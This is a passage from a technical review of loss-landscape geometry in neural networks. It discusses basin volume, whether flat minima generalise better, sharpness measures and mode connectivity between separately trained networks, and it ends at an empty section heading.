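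| Evidence on random solutions | Wider networks | Deeper networks |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization theorem | Worse | Better |
| Peleg and Hein, up to 32 examples | About the same | Worse |
| Pakman and colleagues, 30 to 600 examples | Better in five of six comparisons | Better in three of six |

Pakman and colleagues attribute the differences between their results and Peleg and Hein's to the particular networks and data. If so, we can't infer from a network's size alone whether its typical solutions are good. The extra layers in the toy example above made the simplest function more common, but that helps only if the right function is simple in the same sense.

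### SGD as a Bayesian sampler

The volume hypothesis can explain trained networks only if training finds functions roughly in proportion to the volume of weight space they occupy. Scherlis and Belrose say that Mingard and colleagues (2021) gave evidence for this by comparing SGD with Bayesian sampling. In Bayesian sampling, a function's probability before training is the share of random starting weights that encode it. After training, functions that don't fit the data are ruled out, and the others keep their relative probabilities. If SGD behaves like Bayesian sampling, it finds each function about as often as guess and check does. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) describes the similarity between SGD and uniform sampling as increasingly evident.

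Peleg and Hein object that the approximation Mingard and colleagues used requires infinitely wide networks. In Peleg and Hein's tests, the gap between SGD and random sampling also grows as networks get wider, because SGD improves and random sampling doesn't. Chiang et al. found that the two agreed at one choice of starting weights, but the agreement disappeared when the starting weights were smaller, so it doesn't show that SGD acts as a random sampler.

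Scherlis and Belrose explain why SGD can't sample exactly by volume even inside a single valley. Suppose many runs start at random points, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and follow the gradient downhill without noise. After time $t$, the spread along a direction of curvature $\lambda$ is $e^{-\lambda t}$. At $t=1$ it is 0.37 for a curvature of 1 and 0.000045 for a curvature of 10, a ratio of about 8,000. For the Bayesian posterior, the ratio would be only $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3. Equal noise in all directions would eventually correct this, but SGD's noise is stronger in steep directions. Their basin version avoids the problem because it doesn't cover what happens within a valley.

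To test it, they estimated the probability that randomly drawn starting weights would land in the region around a trained network where the network's predictions barely change. Like Huang and colleagues, they measured how far the region extended in random directions, but they favoured the flatter directions when sampling, because those contribute most of the volume. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimated the probability at about one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$.

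This number means little by itself, because every specific network is astronomically unlikely and the hypothesis depends on how the volumes of different solutions compare. The figure is probably much too low, since it amounts to nearly 12 decimal digits for each of the model's roughly 31 million weights, and a standard 32-bit number holds only about seven. Scherlis and Belrose say that their method usually underestimates the volume and that they don't know by how much.

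The comparison between networks is more informative. Scherlis and Belrose trained one image classifier normally and another with the poisoned loss of Huang and colleagues. As in the earlier study, the poisoned network ended up with the smaller volume, but it had the larger volume for much of training, until it began to overfit. The result fits the hypothesis that training rarely finds bad solutions because they occupy little volume, but it doesn't show that SGD picks basins in proportion to their volume. Scherlis and Belrose propose a more direct test, measuring the volume of starting weights that lead to a given result after training.

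### Volume and the amount of data

Fan and colleagues compared normal solutions with better ones, rather than using poisoned networks, which are artificial examples of bad solutions. They trained networks on different amounts of correctly labelled data and measured all their volumes on the same small training set. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images also fits any 60 of them, so it is a solution to the small problem, as is a network trained on only those 60.

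The network trained on 60 images had by far the larger volume and did much worse on new images. Across their MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments, the network trained on a given amount of data always had a larger volume on that data than networks trained on more. Gradient descent therefore seems to favour large basins, in line with their version of the hypothesis, but large basins don't contain the best networks. Very good solutions exist even for the small training set, but training doesn't find them because they occupy too little space. Peleg and Hein had similarly found that their narrowest network generalised much better when trained on 400 images than on a few dozen.

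More data help by changing which solutions are large. Adding images shrinks nearly every basin, but it shrinks the poor ones faster, until a solution that was once relatively small is the largest. In image tasks the basin's greatest radius followed a power law,

$$r_{\max}\propto D^{\,a},$$

where $D$ is the number of training images and $a$ is negative. For a simple network on MNIST, $a$ was about $-0.18$, so ten times as many images reduced the radius by about a third. In 100,000 dimensions, a reduction of this size in every direction would shrink the volume by a factor of about $10^{18{,}000}$. With 0.1% of the data, this network reached 67.5% on new images, and with all of it 97.7%.

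The pattern has exceptions. In modular arithmetic and in a toy problem with spiral-shaped data, the basins that training found were sometimes smaller than those of networks trained on more data. Large numbers of small basins could account for this, though the differences were also close to the noise in the estimates. The method of Fan and colleagues measures only one basin at a time, so it cannot count the basins in a real network.

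The same limitation may explain why two studies of grokking seem to disagree. Fan and colleagues found that a network's basin shrank steadily while it learned to generalise in modular arithmetic. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* reports that networks that generalise have the most volume at low loss. Both can be true if these networks are spread over a great many narrow basins. Training could then find them easily even if none of the basins is flat.

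## Do flatter solutions generalise better?

Flatter solutions often generalise better, but not reliably. The correlation is strong in some collections of trained networks and absent or reversed in others, and it depends on how one measures flatness. Theorists have recently proved that the flattest solutions generalise for one simple kind of network, but experimenters have also trained very flat networks that fail on most new examples.

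The explanation needs this link because its other parts concern only where algorithms end up. If every algorithm reached a flat region, but flat regions held good and bad networks alike, nothing would follow about test accuracy. People who say that flatness and generalisation are linked can mean any of four claims:

| Claim | Meaning | Does the explanation need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Among trained networks, flatter ones tend to do better on new data | No, though it would be evidence |
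| Necessity | Sharp solutions don't generalise | No |
| Sufficiency | The flat solutions that training reaches generalise | Yes |
| Cause | Making a solution flatter, with all else equal, improves it | Only if flatness is to get the credit |

The explanation could hold even if some sharp solutions generalise well, as long as training algorithms don't depend on them. But it matters whether flatness causes good generalisation. If small weights made networks both flat and accurate, flat regions would still predict that algorithms find similar networks, though the real reason would be whatever keeps the weights small.

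### Batch sizes and large comparisons

When Keskar and colleagues linked large batches to sharp minima and worse generalisation in 2017, they compared batches of 32 to 512 examples with much larger ones. They measured sharpness by the largest rise in loss within a small distance $\epsilon$ of the minimum, roughly

$$\frac{\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L(\theta+\delta)-L(\theta)}{1+L(\theta)} .$$

Batch size could affect flatness and accuracy separately, so this is only evidence of a correlation. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) repeats the comparison with full-batch gradient descent, which has no batch noise, and finds that it neither reaches flat minima nor generalises well. Batch noise may lead to flat minima, which then improve generalisation, but the result is equally consistent with a third factor causing both, such as how well the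 network's inductive biases match the data.

Jiang and colleagues (2020) compared many predictors of generalisation on a large set of networks, trained with different settings on CIFAR-10 and images of house numbers, and found that sharpness correlated strongly with generalisation. Dziugaite and colleagues objected that this protocol can hide the cases where a predictor fails, according to *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023).

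### Sharpness-aware minimisation

A correlation between flatness and accuracy suggests an experiment, which is to search for flat minima on purpose and see whether accuracy improves. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021, does this by minimising the worst loss in a neighbourhood:

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\|\varepsilon\|\le\rho}L(w+\varepsilon).$$

If the bottom of a valley has zero loss and curvature $\lambda$, the highest loss within distance $\rho$ is $\tfrac12\lambda\rho^2$. With $\rho=0.1$, that is 0.5 for a curvature of 100 and 0.005 for a curvature of 1. SAM's objective is therefore lower in the second valley, although the ordinary loss is zero at the bottom of both.

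Finding the worst point exactly would be too slow, so each SAM step approximates it:

1. Compute the gradient at the current weights $w$.
2. Move a distance $\rho$ uphill, to $w+\rho\,\nabla L(w)/\|\nabla L(w)\|$.
3. Compute the gradient there.
4. Return to $w$ and take a downhill step using the second gradient.

A SAM step therefore needs two gradients instead of one. The method has improved accuracy on image tasks, especially for vision transformers, which apply the architecture behind language models to images.

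*Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (Han, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which SAM did more than favour flatter minima, so SAM's results don't by themselves show that flatness causes generalisation. The paper also reports that pushing networks towards flatness brings little improvement, while pushing them away from it does harm. One reason could be that SGD already finds minima that are flat enough.

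### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that one can change a network's flatness at will without changing what it computes. For example, multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by 10 makes its output 10 times larger, and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 cancels the change exactly.

The smallest example has one incoming weight $u$ and one outgoing weight $v$, so the network computes $v\max(ux,0)$. Suppose the only training example has input 1 and correct answer 1, and the loss is $\tfrac12(uv-1)^2$. Every positive pair with $uv=1$ is then a perfect solution:

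| | $u=1,\ v=1$ | $u=10,\ v=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output for a positive input $x$ | $x$ | $x$ |
| Curvature along $u$, which is $v^2$ | 1 | 0.01 |
| Curvature along $v$, which is $u^2$ | 1 | 100 |
| Largest eigenvalue of the Hessian | 2 | 100.01 |

In larger networks too, curvatures along the incoming weights fall by a factor of 100 and those along the outgoing weights rise by a factor of 100. A larger multiplier gives a still sharper copy, so every network that generalises has arbitrarily sharp copies that generalise equally well. If sharpness means raw curvature, then flatness is not necessary for generalisation.

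Volume has the same problem. Each incoming weight now tolerates changes 10 times as large, and each outgoing weight only a tenth as large. If a neuron has 100 incoming weights and 10 outgoing ones, the volume of the box that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber drew around a solution grows by a factor of $10^{100-10}=10^{90}$. Dinh and colleagues also proved that the whole connected region of low loss around any minimum of such a network has infinite volume, because it extends along all the rescaled copies, so by that definition all minima are equally flat.

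The objection shows that sharp copies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 is unstable wherever the largest eigenvalue exceeds 20, so it could settle at the first solution in the table but not the second. Flatness might therefore still predict accuracy among the networks that training produces. The objection also doesn't apply to binary weights, because a weight of $+1$ multiplied by 10 is no longer binary. It bears on whether results from the physicists' models extend to ordinary networks.

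Rescaling can sharpen a minimum without limit, but it can flatten it only so far. If $uv=1$, the largest eigenvalue is $u^2+v^2$, which is never below 2. The flattest version has equal curvature in both weights. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) points out that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had already argued that a minimum should be equally flat in every weight.

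### Measures that ignore rescaling

The most common reply is to disturb each weight in proportion to its size. Kwon and colleagues (2021) called the result adaptive sharpness. For small random disturbances of relative size $\rho$, it is approximately

$$\frac{\rho^2}{2}\sum_i H_{ii}\,w_i^2 ,$$

where $H_{ii}$ is the curvature along weight $i$. In the example above, the sum is $1\times1+1\times1=2$ for the first solution and $0.01\times100+100\times0.01=2$ for the second, so the two copies are now equally flat. The local energy of Pittorino and colleagues works the same way, since its noise is also proportional to the weights.

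Adaptive sharpness removes the effect of moving scale between layers, but it still depends on the overall scale of the outputs. Consider a classifier with one weight $w$, one example, and the cross-entropy loss $\ln(1+e^{-w})$. The product of curvature and squared weight is 0.42 at $w=2$ and 0.0045 at $w=10$. The larger weight gives the same decisions with more confidence, but is about 90 times flatter by this measure. Tsuzuku and colleagues proposed dividing a network's outputs by their spread across the classes, which removes this dependence but measures the flatness of a different loss from the one that training minimised.

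Petzka and colleagues (2021) proposed relative flatness, which combines weights and curvature in a single layer, usually the last. For one training example, let $h$ be the features that enter the last layer, $w_k$ the weights for class $k$, and $p_k$ the predicted probability of that class. With cross-entropy, relative flatness is

$$\kappa=\|h\|^2\Big(\sum_k p_k\|w_k\|^2-\Big\|\sum_k p_k w_k\Big\|^2\Big),$$

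and a low value means a flat solution. The bracket measures how widely the class weights spread around their average. Researchers usually compute a simpler upper bound:

$$B=\|h\|^2\Big(1-\sum_k p_k^2\Big)\sum_k\|w_k\|^2 .$$

Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, showed that this proxy has a new version of the old defect. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class adds the same number to every class's score, and predicted probabilities depend only on differences between scores. This leaves the network and $\kappa$ unchanged but changes $B$. With one feature and three classes whose weights are 1, 0 and $-1$, the last factor in $B$ is 2. Adding 10 to each weight makes it $121+100+81=302$, so the same network looks 151 times sharper.

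Subtracting the average class vector before computing $B$ fixes this defect, and Opazo proved that doing so gives the smallest value of $B$ among all the equivalent copies. The corrected $B$ is still a loose proxy for $\kappa$, and was more than 100 times larger than $\kappa$ in networks trained on modular arithmetic. In ordinary trained image networks, the defect inflated $B$ by only about 10%, so it matters less when comparing networks than when training them to raise or lower $B$.

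### Correlations in larger networks

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether adaptive sharpness predicts accuracy in more modern networks. They compared 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on over a million ImageNet photographs, with different amounts of weight decay, data augmentation and other regularisation. They measured sharpness on the same training images for every network, with and without correcting for output scale. The correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative.

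In several of their other experiments, sharper networks did consistently better on images unlike the training data. The researchers concluded that sharpness mostly tracks training settings such as the learning rate, which can help or hurt accuracy depending on the task.

In convolutional networks, the older standard for images, flatness correlates positively with generalisation, but the strength of the correlation varies between architectures. Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026), in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, derived an exact formula for the curvature of the final layer in networks that average each feature over the image before classifying it. They trained 84 copies of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different optimizers, learning rates and batch sizes. The rank correlation between their relative-flatness score and the gap between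 validation and training loss was 0.76, where 1 is a perfect match. It was 0.44 for another architecture, DenseNet-121, and only 0.12 for VGG-16.

SGD gave flatter solutions and smaller gaps than AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight. Some of the 0.76 may therefore reflect differences between the optimizers, with flatness as a by-product. The score also keeps only the terms for single classes, so adding the same vector to every class changes it, just as it changes $B$.

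Data augmentation, which alters training images by cropping or mixing them, reverses the pattern. Taleghani and colleagues trained 20 networks with each method:

| Augmentation | Test accuracy | Score (lower is flatter) | Correlation with the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 2.51 | 0.58 |
| Cropping and flipping | 82.1% | 4.33 | 0.69 |
| AutoAugment | 82.2% | 4.69 | 0.70 |
| Mixup | 80.6% | 5.04 | 0.73 |

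Flatter networks had smaller gaps within each group, but across groups the flattest networks were the least accurate, by at least seven percentage points. Fan and colleagues saw a similar reversal when they varied the amount of data. Networks trained on fewer images had larger basins and did worse. Flatness may be useful for comparing networks trained on the same data in the same way, but it can mislead when the data change.

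### Is flatness necessary? The grokking experiments

In grokking, a network generalises long after it fits its training data, which lets researchers see what changes when generalisation begins. Han and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers modulo a prime, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by the prime. By the relative-flatness measure, the networks stayed sharp while they memorised and became flat at about the time they began to generalise.

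To test whether the link between flatness and generalisation was more than a coincidence, Han and colleagues trained other networks with the loss $L-\lambda B$, which includes a term that rewards sharpness. An image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with this term reached about 60% accuracy, compared with 78% without it. On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy was 38% with the term and 43% without it. When they removed the term partway through training on CIFAR-10, the sharpness score fell from 2,210 to 1.9 and accuracy recovered. They concluded that relative flatness is potentially necessary for generalisation, provided that the network's features represent the data well and small changes to the features don't change the correct answer.

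The added term does more than make networks sharp. It rewards a large $B$, and $B$ is large when predictions are uncertain, so the term works directly against the cross-entropy loss, as Han and colleagues acknowledge. Lower accuracy could come from that conflict. Opazo also found a problem using pairs of identical networks. He added a common vector to the class weights of one network in each pair, which made its $B$ 100 times larger, then gave both a single training step with the added term. In all 45 pairs, the networks then made different predictions. With the repaired proxy, their predictions stayed the same to nearly the limit of numerical precision.

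Opazo also repeated the longer CIFAR-10 experiment five times. The term lowered accuracy by 10.6 percentage points on average, and accuracy rose by 11.9 points after Opazo removed it and made the scheduled changes to the optimizer. But the runs did not consistently memorise first and generalise later. In three runs, the network fitted the training data without falling ten points behind on new data. In the other two, it fell that far behind without fitting the training data. The experiment shows that the term harms networks, but it leaves open whether exact relative flatness is necessary.

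### Flat networks that memorise

Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, tested sufficiency by using SAM to make networks flat. Harwani trained small transformers on modular addition with SAM, with weight decay (which shrinks every weight slightly at each step), with both, and with neither. None of the 180 runs with SAM alone generalised, whereas 198 of the 200 runs with weight decay did. The results for a one-layer transformer adding modulo 113, with $\rho=0.5$ for SAM, are typical:

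| Training | Runs that generalised | Accuracy on new sums | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Proxy $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 of 5 | 31% | 0.0021 | 48 |
| SAM | 0 of 5 | 42% | 0.00003 | 0.28 |
| Weight decay | 5 of 5 | 100% | 0.055 | 9.2 |
| SAM and weight decay | 5 of 5 | 100% | 1.3 | 1,560 |

The flattest networks got most new sums wrong, while the sharpest got nearly all of them right. By these measures, flatness was neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation.

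Output scale weakens this conclusion. Without weight decay, a network that fits its training data can keep increasing its outputs, which lowers both the cross-entropy loss and the curvature. Some of the flatness may therefore reflect only more confident predictions. Harwani's main correction makes this problem worse because it divides the eigenvalue by the squared size of the weights, and large weights already reduce curvature. The study didn't normalise the outputs or measure the volume of nearby solutions. "Memorising" is also a little too strong, since guessing would get only about 1% of the sums right.

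SAM sped up generalisation when Harwani combined it with weight decay. In the best case, modular addition with the prime 97, the median speed-up was fourfold in epochs (passes through the data). Since SAM needs two gradients per step, the speed-up in computation was about twofold.

Harwani also analysed two ReLU networks that fit the same data but generalise differently. The inputs are lists of $d$ numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the correct answer is the product of the first two. Suppose $d=20$, so there are about a million possible inputs, and 1,000 of them are training examples.

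The memorising network has one neuron per training example. Each neuron's incoming weights copy its example, and a constant of $-19$ is added to the weighted sum. The total is $20-19=1$ for that example and at most $18-19=-1$ for any other input, so the network outputs zero on every input outside the training set. The generalising network has four neurons, one for each combination of the first two signs, and is right on every input.

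Harwani proved that the two networks are equally flat as measured by the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, which is 22 for both in this example. The squared weights sum to 16 in the generalising network and 382,000 in the other, so weight decay strongly favours the generalising one.

Other measures of flatness give different results for the same pair. The memorising network spreads its curvature over 1,000 directions, each with an eigenvalue of 0.022, while the generalising network has a few eigenvalues close to 1. The memorising network is therefore about 45 times flatter by largest eigenvalue. But if the generalising network also has 1,000 neurons and 996 of them are switched off, its loss has curvature in only 76 directions. The volume of weights below a small enough loss threshold is then far larger around the generalising network. Local entropy also counts nearby solutions, so the example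 is stronger evidence against flatness as a general predictor than against the dense-region account.

The example also casts doubt on Harwani's explanation for the speed-up. In a quadratic approximation, SAM is unstable at lower curvatures than gradient descent, so it could leave a memorising solution where gradient descent would stay. But when the two networks' weights have the same scale, the generalising network has the larger eigenvalue, so SAM would leave the generalising solution first.

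### The flattest solutions of simple networks

Rescaling can make any solution sharper, but it can reduce a solution's sharpness only to a certain limit. In *Flatness and Generalization*, Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026) asked whether solutions that generalise badly can reach the lowest such limit. They studied two-layer networks, with at least as many neurons as training examples, learning multi-index models from normally distributed inputs. In a multi-index model, the correct answer depends on only a few hidden directions of the input, for example $\max(\theta_1\cdot x,0)+\max(\theta_2\cdot x,0)$.

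For ReLU networks, they showed that the flattest copy of a solution has a sum of eigenvalues proportional to

$$\sqrt d\,\sum_j|a_j| ,$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs and $a_j$ is the outgoing weight of neuron $j$ after rescaling its incoming weights to length one. Rescaling cannot change this number, so it compares the functions that networks compute rather than their arbitrary scales.

A network whose incoming weights are nearly at right angles to the hidden directions can still fit the training data, but only with larger outgoing weights. Vardhan and colleagues proved that, for ReLU networks, even the flattest copies of such solutions are about $\sqrt n$ times sharper than the best possible, where $n$ is the number of examples. With 10,000 examples, the factor is about 100, up to constants and logarithms.

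They also proved that any solution whose sharpness is within a constant factor of the minimum has a small error on new data, and that this error shrinks as $n$ grows. The theorem holds whatever the directions of the incoming weights, but only if the labels are nearly noiseless. With 10,000 examples and 20,000 neurons, the noise must be below roughly 0.00007 if the labels are of order 1. In experiments with 500 examples and 5,000 neurons, the flattest solution generalised in every test where the rule was a sum over several directions. With a single direction, it did so for every activation function except ReLU.

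Harwani's memorising network seems to contradict these theorems, as do two earlier constructions of flattest solutions that generalise badly. Vardhan and colleagues attribute the earlier cases to artificial data, such as inputs made only of $+1$ and $-1$, which Harwani also uses. Their main theorems also cover only networks without constants like the $-19$ that lets a neuron respond to a single example, though they say the results extend to networks with such constants when the inputs are normally distributed.

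For this kind of network, the theorem proves the claim that the explanation depends on, but only for solutions close to the minimum sharpness. Gradient descent doesn't necessarily reach them. A fixed step size limits the largest eigenvalue but doesn't minimise the sum of the eigenvalues, and SGD's noise can lead to sharper solutions when some outputs are noisier than others.

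## How close are separately trained networks in weight space?

Separately trained networks are usually far apart in weight space, even after their neurons are reordered to match. Flat solutions lie closer to each other than sharp ones do, as the physicists' explanation predicts, but the main evidence is a few small comparisons. Researchers have shown much more often that low-loss paths, sometimes straight lines, connect separate solutions. Connected solutions can still be far apart, because a connected region of weight space can be enormous.

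### Why raw distance misleads

Consider a ReLU network with one input $x$ and two hidden neurons. Its incoming weights are $(3,1)$ and its outgoing weights are $(1,-1)$, so it computes $\max(3x,0)-\max(x,0)$. A second network has incoming weights $(1,3)$ and outgoing weights $(-1,1)$. It has the same two neurons in the opposite order and computes exactly the same function. Yet the distance between the two sets of incoming weights is

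$$\sqrt{(3-1)^2+(1-3)^2}\approx2.83 .$$

If we swap the second network's neurons, together with their outgoing weights, the distance falls to 0.

Averaging the original two networks gives a network whose incoming weights are all 2 and whose outgoing weights are all 0, so it outputs 0 for every input. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have a barrier between them simply because their neurons are in a different order.

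A layer of 512 neurons has $512!$ orderings, or about $10^{1166}$. Training starts from random weights, so chance decides which neuron takes on which role. Suppose two runs learn the same 512 neurons in random orders, and the neurons' incoming weight vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. On average only one neuron is in the same position in both networks, so the layers are about $\sqrt{2\times511}\approx31.97$ apart, almost the same raw distance as the $\sqrt{2\times512}=32$ between two layers with nothing in common.

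Rescaling a ReLU neuron's weights causes a similar problem, because it too can move a network a long way without changing its function.

### Matching the neurons

Several of the physicists behind the dense-region theory designed a procedure that removes both effects before measuring distance. Pittorino, Ferraro and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Networks on Toroids*, proceed as follows:

1. In both networks, divide each hidden neuron's incoming weights by their length and multiply its outgoing weights by the same number. All hidden neurons then have incoming weights of length 1.
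2. In the first hidden layer, compute the cosine of the angle between every neuron of network A and every neuron of network B. Find the one-to-one pairing with the largest total.
3. Put B's neurons in the order of their partners in A, and reorder the weights into the next layer to match.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each hidden layer in turn.

The pairing has to be chosen for all neurons at once. Suppose the first neuron of A has cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with the two neurons of B, and the second has 0.8 and 0.1. Pairing the two most similar neurons first gives a total of $0.9+0.1=1.0$, while the other pairing gives $0.8+0.8=1.6$. Standard algorithms find the best pairing for one layer efficiently.

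If B is a reordered copy of A, the procedure almost surely recovers A exactly. For other pairs, it may not find the shortest possible distance, because the best order for one layer depends on the order of the layers next to it. Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024), in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, note that finding the best order for all layers together is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. The distance measured after alignment is therefore an upper limit on the shortest possible distance.

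Matching neurons also brings unrelated networks closer together. For example, two layers might each have 512 neurons, with each neuron's 784 incoming weights (one per pixel of an MNIST image) pointing in a random direction. The cosine between a neuron in one layer and a neuron in the other is typically about 0.04, but with 512 candidates to choose from, matched pairs average about 0.10. Matching therefore shortens the distance between the layers by about 5%. A fair test of whether trained networks are close has to compare them with random networks that have also been matched.

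### Flat and sharp solutions compared

Pittorino and colleagues used this procedure for the most direct test so far of whether flat solutions lie near one another. They trained three kinds of solution:

- Flat solutions came from replicated SGD, with five coupled copies.
- Standard solutions came from ordinary SGD with momentum.
- Sharp solutions came from a deliberately bad starting point. The network first learned images with random labels, and plain SGD then trained it on the correct ones.

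The networks were a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons, a small convolutional network, and VGG16, a much larger convolutional network. The first two were trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and VGG16 only on CIFAR-10. All were trained for 300 epochs, and every solution had a training error below 1%. Flatness was measured by local energy, the average rise in training error when random noise is added to the weights. The solutions ranked in the expected order of flatness, and flatter ones made fewer errors on new images.

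After normalisation and alignment, flatter solutions were consistently closer to each other than sharper ones. Normalised neurons all have length 1, so the shortest path between two solutions is a set of arcs on spheres instead of a straight line. The barrier, which is the highest training error on this path, was lowest between flat solutions and highest between sharp ones. Reordering the neurons accounted for most of the reduction in barriers. Normalisation mainly made the error rise more slowly near the flatter end of the path.

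This gives only relative support to the fourth link of the explanation, that different algorithms find solutions near one another. Flat solutions are closer together than sharp ones, but not necessarily close. The team had only five pairs for each combination of solution types and described its sampling as very limited. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the barrier between two flat solutions was still around 20% training error. The bad starting point may also account for some of the extra distance between sharp solutions. Each of these networks first memorised random labels, and any remaining effect of that would push them apart regardless of sharpness.

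In the same study, Pittorino and colleagues trained a network with 101 hidden neurons and binary weights on 1,503 artificial examples, then repeated the experiment with more and more weights. As they added weights, all three kinds of solution became flatter and generalised better. The solutions also moved further apart, but they became better connected, with the barriers between them falling towards zero. Aligning the networks had little effect on these barriers.

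In binary networks with two hidden layers trained on 10,000 MNIST digits, alignment lowered both distances and barriers, but the barriers didn't seem to approach zero as the network grew. The barriers stayed large in deeper binary networks, especially in a convolutional one.

### A dense centre with arms

Pittorino and colleagues interpret their results using a geometry that earlier theory suggested for the binary perceptron, where high-margin solutions form the dense cores. In this proposed geometry, the densest regions sit together at the centre and progressively sharper solutions branch outwards, like the arms of an octopus.

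Suppose each solution lies on its own arm and the arms are at right angles to one another. Two flat solutions at distance 1 from the centre are then $\sqrt2\approx1.4$ apart, and two sharp ones at distance 3 are about 4.2 apart. The midpoint between the flat solutions is 0.7 from the centre, where solutions are dense. The midpoint between the sharp ones is 2.1 from the centre, in the gap between two arms, so the error there should be high.

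A path that bends inwards could avoid the gap. To look for one, the researchers took the midpoint between two aligned solutions, trained it with SGD to zero error, and joined it to both solutions. In most cases these bent paths had no barrier, and even for VGG16 the error never rose above 0.1%. The trained midpoints were also closer to the flatter of the two solutions, as expected if flat solutions lie nearer the centre.

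The evidence doesn't distinguish an octopus shape from other shapes, though, because any arrangement with sharper solutions further from a common centre gives the same order of distances, with or without arms. Bent low-loss paths are also so common between neural networks that finding them is little evidence for this shape in particular.

### From bent paths to straight ones

In 2018, Draxler et al. and Garipov et al. built curved low-loss paths between separately trained image networks without relying on flatness. Garipov et al. found that two straight segments joined at one bend were enough. Later theory showed that curved paths are easier to find in wider networks. *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) adds a theorem for shallow ReLU networks that doesn't cover straight paths.

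Frankle and colleagues took up straight paths in 2020, partly with networks that share early training. The barrier on a straight line between solutions $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ is

$$B=\max_{0\le\lambda\le1}\Big[L\big(\lambda\theta_a+(1-\lambda)\theta_b\big)-\lambda L(\theta_a)-(1-\lambda)L(\theta_b)\Big].$$

Separately trained networks usually have a high loss barrier on the straight line between their weights. If both networks have a loss of 0.2 and the highest loss on the line is 1.9, the barrier is 1.7. According to *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026), which studies paths between AdamW and Muon solutions, this barrier often disappears after correcting for the networks' symmetries.

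Entezari and colleagues proposed the strongest version of this idea in 2021. They conjectured that if two networks trained with SGD are wide enough, there is almost always some reordering of one network's neurons that leaves little or no loss barrier on the straight line between them. If so, many SGD solutions would lie in one low-loss basin once their neurons were suitably reordered. This would fit the physicists' picture, since different runs would reach the same region.

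Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa tested the conjecture in 2022 with three methods, together called Git Re-Basin. Weight matching reorders one network's neurons to minimise the distance between the two networks' weights. Activation matching pairs neurons that respond similarly to the same inputs. The third method searches directly for the order that gives the lowest loss at the midpoint between the networks. These methods removed the barrier between some networks, but only very wide ones. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-20, a standard small image network, had to be 32 times its usual width, and so have about 1,000 times as many weights.

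Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, point out that the original results, which Jordan and colleagues later extended to other networks, also required a particular type of normalisation. In their experiments, ResNet-20 at its normal width, or twice that, still had large barriers after alignment. At 16 times the normal width, moving a network 10% of the way towards its aligned partner raised test accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average. Moving it towards an unaligned partner lowered accuracy by 0.07 points, and moving it in a random direction had no effect. The gain from alignment is small, but it shows that separate runs have something in common.

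### Barriers can vanish while distance remains

It is natural to assume that alignment removes barriers by bringing networks close together. The 2024 study by Ito and colleagues shows that it hardly does. They trained pairs of networks, aligned them by weight matching, and measured the distance before and after:

| Network and data | Distance before | Distance after | Reduction | Loss barrier at the midpoint |
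|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 799.5 | 746.5 | 6.6% | 0.035 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 710.8 | 661.1 | 7.0% | 0.167 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 121.9 | 100.0 | 17.9% | −0.183 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 81.2 | 64.8 | 20.3% | −0.033 |

A negative barrier means the midpoint has a lower loss than the average of the two ends. If we assume the unaligned networks' weight vectors are perpendicular and equal in length, a 7% reduction in distance leaves an angle of about 82 degrees, and a 20% reduction leaves about 69 degrees. The aligned networks are therefore much closer to perpendicular than to identical.

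Separately trained networks are also too far apart for the curvature at each one to predict the loss between them. For ResNet-20, a formula based on the slope and the Hessian at the two solutions predicted a barrier of 7.5, about 45 times the actual one. Flatness near one solution therefore gives little information about the path to another.

Ito and colleagues searched directly for the neuron order that gave the lowest loss at the midpoint between VGG11 networks. The distance between the networks was 799.5 before reordering and 799.8 after, yet the loss barrier after reordering was only 0.06.

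One explanation for the success of weight matching is that it mainly aligns the few directions that matter most in each layer. A weight matrix stretches inputs strongly along some directions and weakly along others, and the inputs a layer receives from the previous one lie mostly along the strong directions. Suppose a layer multiplies inputs by 4 along one direction and by 1 along 100 others. Two unrelated layers of this kind are $\sqrt{2(16+100)}\approx15.2$ apart. If matching aligns the strong direction perfectly and leaves the rest unrelated, the distance falls only 7%, to $\sqrt{2\times100}\approx14.1$, but the two layers now treat any input along the strong direction identically.

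The direct search gives a weaker kind of connection. Ito and colleagues aligned networks B and C to a third network, A, and found a smaller barrier on the straight line between B and C when they used weight matching than when they used the direct search. A low barrier between two networks therefore doesn't imply that both belong to a region shared with other networks.

### Very wide networks need no alignment

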